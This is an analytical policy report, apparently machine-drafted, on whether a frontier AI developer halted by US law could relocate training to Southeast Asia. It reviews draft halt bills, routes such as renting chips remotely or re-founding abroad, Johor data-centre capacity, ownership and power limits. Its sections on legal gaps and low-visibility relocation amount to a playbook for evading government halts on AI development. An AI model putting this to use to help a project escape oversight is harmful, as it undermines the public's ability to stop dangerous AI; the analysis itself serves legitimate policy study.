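# Would Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand Shelter an AI Project Fleeing a Halt?

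## What it would mean for a halted AI project to move to Southeast Asia

Building an advanced AI system takes many thousands of specialised chips, a large supply of electricity and a team of engineers, none of which has to be in the country where the developer is based. A developer whose government ordered it to stop could therefore try to carry on abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are obvious places to consider because they all have data centres and an American order has no automatic effect there.

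A *data centre* is a building or campus that houses computers along with the power supply and cooling they need. A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model. Many chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting a very long list of numbers, called the model's *weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further, and the weights can be sent across a border as easily as any other computer file.

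The landlords that matter most are *hyperscalers* and *colocation operators*. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own or lease data centres worldwide and rent out the computers inside. Colocation operators provide space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own computers. A hyperscaler can cut off a customer in Malaysia from an office in Seattle, while a colocation operator would have to cut the power to its tenant's computers.

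### Halts, pauses and building bans

A *halt* is a binding government order to stop developing or training an AI system. The *home state* is the state that ordered the halt, and the *host state* is the one where the project would continue. News reports use similar words for several other measures that give a developer much less reason to leave.

A company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes, so it has nobody to flee. Staff who disagree with the pause can resign and start again elsewhere without defying a government, though they may break a contract. The question of a voluntary pause has come up at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2026 the company called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Some Anthropic employees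 have since asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carry on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the suggestion, according to a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun, excerpted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Bans on building data centres are also a separate matter, because a developer that builds in Malaysia when it cannot build in New York is obeying the law. New York's governor signed an order in July 2026 that stops new construction above 50 megawatts for one year, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. In November American voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by the count in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such bans may well push construction towards Southeast Asia.

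A government can also control a model's release. In July 2026 the US government cleared OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to release its GPT-5.6 model, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Withholding clearance keeps a finished model off the market but does not by itself stop the company from training the next one.

### Where halt powers stand in December 2026

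No halt is in force in the United States, and the powers drafted to impose one exist only in bills and recommendations. However, President Trump said in September that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most useful text for working out what a halt would look like. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a *frontier model*, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶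 operations.

The Secretary would have to find an *imminent catastrophic risk*, which is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

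Orders would come in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. A developer would wait at most 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the halt again, and moving a large project abroad could easily take longer. Moving makes sense only for a developer that expects repeated renewals or faces a longer ban.

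Two clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives bill would matter to a project that moved abroad. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, it would also cover any fine-tuned, pruned or merged version of the halted model, and any later model trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs or weights. Each violation could cost $10 million, each day would count as a new violation, and wilful violators would risk up to ten years in prison.

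The fine is a weaker deterrent than prison. Hashim and colleagues reported that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Fines for one violation a day would come to $3.65 billion a year, less than 0.3% of that. Prison terms fall on individuals, who would have to leave the country and stay away to avoid them.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) adds that this procedure would be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The July bill would therefore create a power to order a halt and prevent federal actors, including the president, from ordering one on those grounds by any other means.

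Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from *recursive self-improvement*, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without people. The bill text had not been released a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the July clauses on affiliates and derived models may still change. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the revision among three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision.

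Of the other two, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, comes closer to a halt. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. If computing power counted as such an input, a limit would work as a partial halt. A developer could train up to its allowance at home and might be tempted to do the rest abroad.

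The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast explains that it covers only systems a company offers to others, so a model still in training would fall outside it. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes a much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would freeze development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, so a developer could not simply wait out the halt. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

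Overriding a presidential veto of any of these bills would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that sits from January. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

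California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a four-person expert panel, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under the proposals, state officials could order an AI system they consider dangerous to be shut down immediately if its developer refused to contain it. The panel would also let the government limit the use of AI to design AI, and would require large developers to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Legislators could file bills from 7 December at the earliest. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said that he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to Hashim and colleagues.

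A shutdown order for a system already running is narrower than a halt to training, while the limits on AI-designed AI come closer to a training halt. Depending on how the legislature drafted the law, a developer that wanted to escape a Californian order might consider Texas long before Malaysia. A foreign refuge would be worth the trouble only if the halt were federal or imposed by several governments together.

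### Three ways to move

A project could remotely rent computing power in the host state, move its chips and staff there, or re-establish itself as a company under the host's law. Each option would require something quite different from the host.

| Way to move | What must cross the border | What the host must supply | What the host must permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from afar | Code, training data, weights, payments | A working data centre with enough free advanced chips | Use of those chips by a foreign customer |
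| Ship chips and staff | Chips, servers and network equipment; engineers; code, data and weights | Building space, electricity, cooling | Imports, work visas, a power connection |
| Re-found the company | Founders and key staff, capital, rights to the code and weights | A legal home, plus chips or the space and power for them | Registration, foreign ownership, operation despite the halt |

**Renting from afar** is the quickest option because the developer only has to send data over a network. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a line carrying ten gigabits a second can move in about half an hour. To resume an interrupted training run, the developer also needs a record of the training process, which can be several times larger but would still take only hours to send. The host government would not have to do anything and might not know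 about the move.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged something similar, though it involved export controls rather than a halt. In July, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported his claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and used remotely. A US rule of November 2026 now addresses such remote use.

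Renting computing power abroad, though, leaves a halted project's staff within reach of the home state's police. If the project rents from an American hyperscaler, the home state can reach that company as well.

**Shipping chips and staff** removes the dependence on a cloud company, but it is slow and visible. According to Transformer, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in leaked remarks to investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. The number would differ for other chips, but a project moving anything like that many would have to get them through customs and find a building with enough power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would issue the halt, and the Secretary also oversees the agency that licenses American chip exports.

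**Re-founding the company** requires the most from the host country. The new firm needs registration, bank accounts and visas, and sooner or later the host government will have to answer a request from the home state to close it. The law as drafted in July covers the simplest version of this move. Under American law, the order would still apply to a firm that took over the halted developer's business as its successor or kept training the developer's weights.

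A harder case is a group of former employees who leave independently, take no files and train a new model from scratch. They do not appear to be successors to the old company or to be acting in concert with it, and their model would not derive from the halted one, so the Secretary might need a new order against them. They would also lose the project's most valuable asset and have to pay for the whole training run again. The host country's law would largely determine whether any American order bound either kind of firm there.

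A project would probably combine these methods, for instance by founding a company in one country and renting chips in a neighboring one.

### The four possible hosts

The evidence on how the four governments would treat such a project is indirect. Their willingness to shelter a halted developer can only be inferred from how they have handled diverted chips, foreign investment, scarce electricity and American export rules.

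**Malaysia** is a federation. The most relevant state here is Johor, at the southern tip of the peninsula, across a narrow strait from Singapore. State governments control land, while the federal government in Kuala Lumpur controls foreign trade and most immigration. A project that brought its own chips and needed a new site would have to satisfy both.

**Singapore** is a wealthy city-state and a regional centre for finance, law and technology companies. It has little land for large data centres, but it is a convenient place to register a company that operates them elsewhere. Lau and colleagues report that Singapore is the base of Megaspeed, a data-centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

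**Indonesia** is by far the largest of the four, an archipelago of more than 280 million people. The Jakarta region is its main domestic market for computing. The island of Batam is a short ferry ride from Singapore and, like Johor, has the land that Singapore lacks.

**Thailand** is the only US treaty ally of the four and also has close economic ties with China. Kratsios's claim about Kimi K3 has already drawn Thailand into the American debate over who may use advanced chips remotely.

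## How much computing the four countries have, and who controls it

A halted project would need either computers that are already running or a building with enough power to run its own. Southeast Asia has gained much of its data-centre capacity since 2023. Much of it is in Johor, partly because Singapore had stopped companies from building data centres there.

### How Singapore's limits helped Johor

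Singapore, short of land, water and energy, stopped new data-centre construction in 2019. It lifted the moratorium in 2022 but brought in strict sustainability standards and capacity limits, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region*. Developers looked across the strait to Johor, where industrial land cost a fraction of the price and data could reach Singapore in under five milliseconds.

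A data centre's size is usually given as its *IT load*, the electric power in megawatts (MW) that its computers draw, excluding cooling. Johor had 94 MW in operation in 2023 and 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reported in Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). Singapore grew far more slowly. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025) put Johor at about half of Singapore's capacity in July 2025. The two are probably close to level now, since Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026) forecasts that Singapore will grow only from 1,110 MW to 1,154 MW.

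The moratorium does not explain all of Johor's growth. Over 90% of Johor's present capacity opened after 2023, when the moratorium had already ended, although Singapore was still rationing capacity. Demand for AI computing was also rising everywhere. In RETalk Asia (2024), Cushman & Wakefield attributed the growth to spillover from Singapore, low costs, ready infrastructure and the speed at which developers could build. Malaysia also worked to attract data centres. In 2023 its main electricity utility launched a scheme to connect them to the grid within 12 months, down from more than three years, according to Fortune (2025).

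*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) covers a different kind of rule and many more countries. It tests whether a country gets more data centres when it restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. It counts the data centres opened in each country each year from 2010 to 2024, and records when each of 63 countries first adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It then compares those countries with others that had no such law or had not yet adopted one.

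After a strict law, there were on average 0.83 extra openings a year, an increase of roughly a third. But the standard error was 1.25, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 openings a year to a gain of 3.3. The estimate is more precise for countries with above-median GDP, at 1.20 extra openings with a standard error of 0.34. For the smaller economies, it is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

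Kässi and Lehdonvirta also found no sign that a country's neighbours gained or lost data centres when it tightened its data-transfer law. This does not contradict Johor's gains from Singapore's moratorium, which gave companies a reason to build elsewhere, whereas a data-transfer law gives them a reason to build at home. The study also counts sites rather than megawatts, so a small server hall counts the same as a giant campus.

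The study's results for cryptocurrency data centres are closer to a halted project's situation. Those sites process no personal data, and privacy laws had no effect on where companies built them. The location of a training run probably depends more on chips and electricity than on privacy law, so the study is little help in predicting it.

The American building bans of 2026, such as New York's, are much more like Singapore's moratorium. Two analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect Malaysia to benefit from hyperscalers that face such restrictions at home, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. The bans are only months old, so any building they have pushed abroad would hardly show up in capacity figures yet.

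A company that builds elsewhere because of a ban keeps the help of its banks, landlords and chip suppliers. A halt on a training run applies to the developer itself, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind anyone who knowingly acted in concert with the developer. Each of those firms would therefore have to consider its own legal position before helping to move the run.

An AI developer with a half-trained model and idle engineers would want chips within weeks, while a company with a building project can wait for land, permits and a grid connection. Yondr, a data-centre developer, handed over its first 25 MW in Johor about three years after it entered the Malaysian market, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Yondr's first milestone at Johor data centre*.

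### Capacity in each country

Operating capacity is the most useful figure for a project that needs computing quickly. Estimates of future capacity vary so much that they are of little use without their definitions. Cushman & Wakefield counts a site as under construction once work has started and the operator has announced an opening date, and as planned once an operator has publicly committed to it. By those definitions, Johor has 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. The property firm JLL put the amount under construction in Johor in April at 1,800 MW, three times Cushman & Wakefield's figure, according to Ong in *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*. Knight Frank puts Johor's pipeline at 8,542 MW, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

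Malaysia's official national figures are higher still. Its investment minister said in November that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The Business Times reported that only 55 of them were operating. Industry estimates put Malaysia's existing capacity at around 1,400 MW, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and even the operating sites draw much less power than the authorities have approved.

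Southeast Asia had 2,382 MW under construction in the first half of 2026. Malaysia accounted for 1,039 MW and Thailand for 859 MW, leaving 484 MW for the rest of the region, including Singapore and Indonesia. Indonesia's operating capacity exceeds 300 MW, according to the rating agency Moody's, cited by TechNode Global.

Thailand's capacity is the hardest to estimate. Knight Frank's forecast for Bangkok ends at 402 MW, less than half of what Cushman & Wakefield counts as under construction in the whole country. The gap may be partly because Thai developers are putting their large campuses in the Eastern Economic Corridor, an industrial zone outside the capital, as the research firm BMI describes in TechNode Global.

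| Country | Operating | Under construction | Planned or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 1,400 MW (The Straits Times), with 1,110 MW in Johor (Yaacob) | 1,039 MW, with 602 MW in Johor (Yaacob) | 2,486 MW planned in Johor (Yaacob) |
| Singapore | About 1,110 MW, the start of the forecast (Knight Frank) | Part of the region's remaining 484 MW | 1,154 MW at the end of the forecast (Knight Frank) |
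| Indonesia | Over 300 MW (TechNode Global) | Part of the region's remaining 484 MW | 904 MW in Jakarta at the end of the forecast (Knight Frank) |
| Thailand | 122 MW in Bangkok, the start of the forecast (Knight Frank) | 859 MW (Yaacob) | 402 MW in Bangkok at the end of the forecast (Knight Frank) |

These totals include both AI chips and the ordinary servers that run shops, banks and video apps. Training an AI model requires *graphics processing units* (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform many calculations at once. Ordinary servers rely on *central processing units* (CPUs), which are not a practical substitute in any quantity.

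The research organisation Epoch AI estimates AI capacity site by site from satellite pictures, company statements and visible cooling equipment. It converts different chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Its largest estimate in the four countries is for a campus in Johor that belongs to DayOne, a Singapore-based colocation operator. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates the campus at 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of the computing power at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI site Epoch AI knows of.

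The other AI sites with published figures are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) puts Oracle's site in Indonesia at 72 MW and 84,000 H100-equivalents. In Singapore, the telecoms company Singtel runs a 6 MW AI cloud, of which it has installed 4 MW, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

The Nusajaya figure may be too high. Satellite images show how much cooling a building has but not which chips it holds. A person familiar with DayOne told The Straits Times that TikTok leases just under 40% of the capacity customers have booked across all of DayOne's markets, and uses it for CPU computing rather than AI. If much of that capacity is at Nusajaya, the campus has far fewer AI chips than its power supply suggests.

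### Who rents the computers and who owns them

A rack in Johor can have a landlord from one country, a tenant from another who owns the chips, and users from a third. Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose who the users are. Malaysia is drafting a law that would make companies disclose operators, locations, electricity use and the number of imported GPUs, but users are not on the list as The Business Times describes it.

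**Chinese companies** are the largest group of customers by most accounts. The Straits Times reported industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 MW, or 700 MW, serves the Chinese market. But industry and government sources also told the newspaper that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. That would be roughly 1,000 MW for ByteDance alone, so both estimates can be right only if they measure different things.

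The lower estimate seems safer because American and Malaysian companies also have large sites in Johor, which probably could not all fit into the remaining 10%. Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, though that cap does not apply to landlords that only rent out space. Whichever estimate is right, Chinese customers do not necessarily use the space for AI, as TikTok's use of CPUs shows.

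**American hyperscalers** are large and growing customers. Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft make up most of the clients of the Malaysian builders that Kenanga follows, according to The Business Times. Oracle leases its Batam site from DayOne. The person familiar with DayOne said that four of its five largest customers, including Oracle, were non-Asian companies. But The Business Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* reports that ByteDance is the biggest customer.

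**Local companies** own land and buildings but seem to use little of the computing themselves. YTL Power is the best Malaysian candidate for a large AI site. It runs advanced Nvidia chips at its 600 MW data-centre park in Kulai, Johor, according to EdgeProp's *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*. Its customers include global hyperscalers, according to W.Media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025). Singtel says its small AI cloud serves only customers in Singapore, mostly public bodies and research agencies.

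DayOne does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It has its headquarters in Singapore but began as the overseas arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. Its two largest shareholders are the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse, according to *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026).

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied the same question worldwide. They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries, checked each result by hand and found 775 projects outside the United States, some running and others only planned. They recorded who operated each building or the cloud service in it, because a government has legal power over its own companies even when the computers are abroad.

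American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of total investment value, which Richardson and colleagues used as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, representing 5% of the value, while projects run by operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the value. Every AI project with information on its GPUs used GPUs designed by an American company.

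These shares are probably a poor guide to Johor. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the capacity at Nusajaya opened. They also found no operator for 53% of the projects, worth 36% of the total value, and counted operators rather than the tenants who rent from them. A building full of ByteDance's servers could therefore be listed under its landlord's name or with no operator at all.

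Of the Malaysian projects in the sample, 30% had reported delays, cancellations or similar trouble, against 12% for the sample as a whole. A halted AI project that relied on a new building would have to allow for that risk.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose the developer wants 100,000 current Nvidia chips. Each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network equipment, so the IT load is about 200 MW.

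Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, the usual basis for counting training operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of their maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ operations

The latest expansion at Nusajaya provides a check on the power figure. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne added 233 MW and 302,000 H100-equivalents there between January and October 2026. If the new chips are all current models, each worth about 2.5 H100s, there are roughly 121,000 of them, with 1.9 kilowatts for each.

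The total can also be checked against the same figures. At Nusajaya's ratio of chips to power, 200 MW would support 259,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI rates each at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and chips run about half as fast at 16 bits. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, they would perform 8.0 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. Oracle's Batam site has slightly fewer chips for its power, and its ratio gives 7.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI works out the number of chips partly from the power supply, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks, but it does show that the example is consistent with how analysts think such sites work.

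The 40% and the 90 days are assumptions. If the chips achieved 30% of their maximum, the total would fall to about 6 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it would rise to nearly 10²⁷. Training at 8-bit precision could nearly double the number of operations.

Even the low figure is well above the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, among the largest published for any model up to then. Developers seldom disclose totals for newer models, and the biggest runs of late 2026 may well be larger, since Colossus 2 alone has nearly six times the computing power of this cluster. The project in this example could therefore do serious frontier work, though its training run might not be the largest to date.

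Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50% to the IT load, according to Epoch AI, so the site would need a supply of 240 to 300 MW. At Nusajaya's estimated cost for the latest expansion, 200 MW of buildings and chips comes to about $7.6 billion.

### Where the cluster would fit

A training run needs its chips close together in one cluster because they exchange data constantly, which rules out much of the region. Singtel's entire AI cloud has 3% of the power the cluster would need. Singapore has provisionally allocated new capacity to four operators, but even with 50 MW each, none could house the cluster alone. One of them, Digital Realty, does not expect to finish its building until 2029. Oracle's site on Batam is about a third of the necessary size. Thailand has enough capacity under construction for a 200 MW campus, but a project that had to move now could not wait for it.

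Johor has several campuses that are large enough by their stated capacity. Princeton Digital Group's *Why Malaysia?* lists one of 200 MW and plans for another of 300 MW. Yondr has a 300 MW campus whose first building is a 98 MW AI data centre for a single client. Empyrion Digital (2025) announced a campus of over 200 MW in five buildings, with an initial power allocation of 145 MW and a first phase due at the end of 2026. YTL's park could also be large enough, depending on how much of its 600 MW is ready.

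Nusajaya is the site that could most clearly hold the whole cluster today. Its four newest buildings have a combined 233 MW, and the project would need nearly all of that capacity. It would also need fast connections between the buildings, and Epoch AI notes that buildings at the sites it tracks may or may not share a network.

A fleeing project would find little room in Johor's data centers because other companies already occupy them. Only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space was vacant in the first half of 2026. If that rate applied to all 1,110 MW of operating capacity, less than 8 MW would be available.

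The project could ask an existing tenant for its computers. DayOne is a colocation operator, so it could not hand them over itself, and if it evicted the tenant, the project would probably get only empty racks. The owner of the chips at Nusajaya would have to agree, and Epoch AI lists that owner as unknown. An American hyperscaler would be no use, since the home state could forbid it to help. A Chinese owner might care less about the order, but it would have to give up scarce chips that it presumably rented the space to use.

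If the project arrived with its own chips, it would need DayOne to remove paying customers. DayOne says it has 1,000 MW under long-term contracts across all its markets, and 15 customers have booked 2,300 MW in total. Breaking those contracts would invite lawsuits and alarm the lenders behind a $7.2 billion loan that a group of seven banks and other financiers arranged for the Johor business.

DayOne has already moved to drop a smaller tenant over trouble with Washington. In November the United States blacklisted Singapore's Megaspeed over the suspected diversion of chips. DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day and told them it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. That unit had 18 MW. The example cluster would need 11 times as much, and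 DayOne would be clearing the space for a company in trouble with a government.

Data-centre space could become easier to find. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia may never materialise because of the new American rules. Landlords with half-finished buildings and no Chinese tenants might be less choosy about who moved in. But they would still depend on banks, and a Malaysian investment banker told the newspaper that "no lender will touch" a company once the United States opens an investigation into it.

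## Electricity and water limits

The 200 MW cluster would need 240 to 300 MW with cooling. Johor has too little vacant space for it, so the project would have to build a new site or take over an occupied one. A new site needs a power connection and usually a large supply of water. In Malaysia, the federal government has the main authority over electricity, while the states control water.

### How a data centre gets electricity

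Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the state-run utility, supplies Peninsular Malaysia. Before building, a developer needs approval from the Data Centre Task Force, a federal body co-chaired by the investment and digital ministers. According to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026), applicants must show proof of finance and evidence of real customers, such as *offtake agreements*, in which customers commit to using the capacity. A halted developer would be its own customer, so it would have to tell the two ministers who it was or persuade another company to apply in its place.

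The Task Force approves only projects that fit its plans for the local grid, according to *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%*. In Johor, a committee of 20 agencies also reviews a project's electricity and water needs before the developer can seek planning permission, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026).

TNB then has to connect the site. Its fast track, the Green Lane Pathway, takes at least 12 months and had delivered 33 projects by March 2026, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). The rating agency S&P puts the wait in other large Asia-Pacific markets at three to five years, as reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. Twelve months is still slow for a developer under a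 halt. If the halt came under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to renew the final order three times for it to outlast that wait.

Data centres used to reserve far more power than they needed, and TNB risked building lines and substations that nobody paid for. The supply contract now requires data centres to declare their demand year by year and use at least 85% of it during the first four years. They pay RM8.50 (US$2.07) a month for every kilowatt of shortfall. Large users also face a connected load charge for six years from the date of connection.

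These terms suit a landlord that plans to stay for decades. A project that left after one training run would break them, but the penalty would be small. If it declared 300 MW for each of the four years, trained for three months and then switched everything off, it would owe about $530,000 a month, assuming TNB counts the shortfall from the 85% threshold. Over the remaining 45 months, that would total about $24 million, or 0.3% of the estimated $7.6 billion for the buildings and chips.

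Data center operators in Malaysia may soon have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, under a planned law described in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports that short commitments by some operators could make it harder to recover the cost of new power stations and lines. A developer that might leave as soon as the halt ended would add to that risk.

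The price of electricity would hardly matter. In July 2025 the base tariff for Peninsular Malaysia rose from 39.96 to 45.62 sen (hundredths of a ringgit) per kilowatt-hour, according to w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia brace for higher electricity bills* (2025). Varadhan and Tang, in *Malaysia data centres battle higher power costs, unclear pricing*, quote a consultant's estimate that the change would cost a 100 MW site an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The consultant said some investors might wait and watch as a result.

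At the new base rate, electricity for a 90-day run on the example cluster would cost about $58 million to $72 million. Data centres pay a special tariff that may differ from the base rate, plus a fuel surcharge. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that tariffs for data-centre investors need revising and that the government would study a tiered system, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt mulls multi-tier electricity rate for data centres*. But even if the price doubled, the electricity would cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and chips.

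### Whether the unused power is available

According to S&P, Malaysian data centres used 850 MW in 2025, 55% of the 1,550 MW that the authorities had approved for them. The unused 700 MW would be enough for two clusters like the one in the example.

A Malaysian government report gives a lower figure for 2025, 710 MW, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* (2026). The two figures probably measure different things. Data centres drew 1,050 MW in the first quarter of 2026, 24% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). That implies about 850 MW in the last quarter of 2025, so S&P's figure fits the end of the year. The government's could be an average for the whole year.

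Existing customers are already growing into the unused 700 MW. *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (Choy, 2026) cites a minister's reply to parliament that data centres were using 1,102 MW by April 2026, which is 252 MW more than S&P's figure for 2025. The approved total had also risen, to 2,050 MW, so the share in use was still only 54%, up from the 47% that The Vibes reported for June 2025. The share stays near half because the authorities keep approving new demand while customers are still filling their halls.

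TNB has also promised these customers much more power than the approved 2,050 MW. It supplies 36 operating data centres with a planned capacity of about 4,500 MW, according to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). Another 23 under construction have a maximum demand of 3,800 MW. The approved figure is probably what operators have declared for the current stage, and the 4,500 MW is what the same sites will eventually be able to draw. If so, the unused power is the next portion of a much larger amount that TNB has already promised.

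Data centres are taking up the capacity quickly. *TM Secures 280 MW Power Supply For Johor Data Centre* (Chee, 2026) reports that in January a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and Singtel's data-centre arm secured 280 MW for a single site in Iskandar Puteri, Johor. That is about what the example cluster would need. Several more data centres were due to open in November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国数据中心扩张 今年全国用电量料增5%* (2026).

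The shortfall penalty is unlikely to make any operator give up its share. If it had applied to all 1,550 MW in 2025, the whole industry would have owed about $1 million a month. An operator that expects to fill its data halls within a year or two would willingly pay its part of that.

TNB also could not simply redirect spare power between customers. The lines and substations serve particular sites, so a project could use an operator's unused supply only by moving into that operator's buildings. An operator with a live connection and no tenant would have good reason to accept the project.

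### Whether there are enough power stations

A grid's *reserve margin* is its generating capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. In Peninsular Malaysia it fell from 29% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, according to the Energy Commission's *ST Performance Booklet* (2026). S&P considers 20 to 25% the best range. The 2025 margin is at the top of that range, so the peninsula is not yet short of power, although The Business Times describes the present margin as the lower bound.

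The reserve margin is shrinking, though. The peninsula's peak demand reached a record 21,469 MW on 23 April 2026, about 2% above the 2025 peak. If generating capacity has not changed since 2025, demand could rise by only about another 450 MW before the margin fell below 20%. The example cluster would use more than half of that.

Malaysia will open no new gas-fired power stations in 2026 or 2027, but it needs another 9,000 MW of gas-fired capacity by 2032 to meet demand and replace old coal plants, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). S&P says a worldwide shortage of gas turbines has already delayed some projects. In May, TNB forecast that demand would grow 4.5 to 5.5% for the year, but it rose 8.3% in the first nine months, according to The Rakyat Post's *Keeping Rakyat At Heart* (2026).

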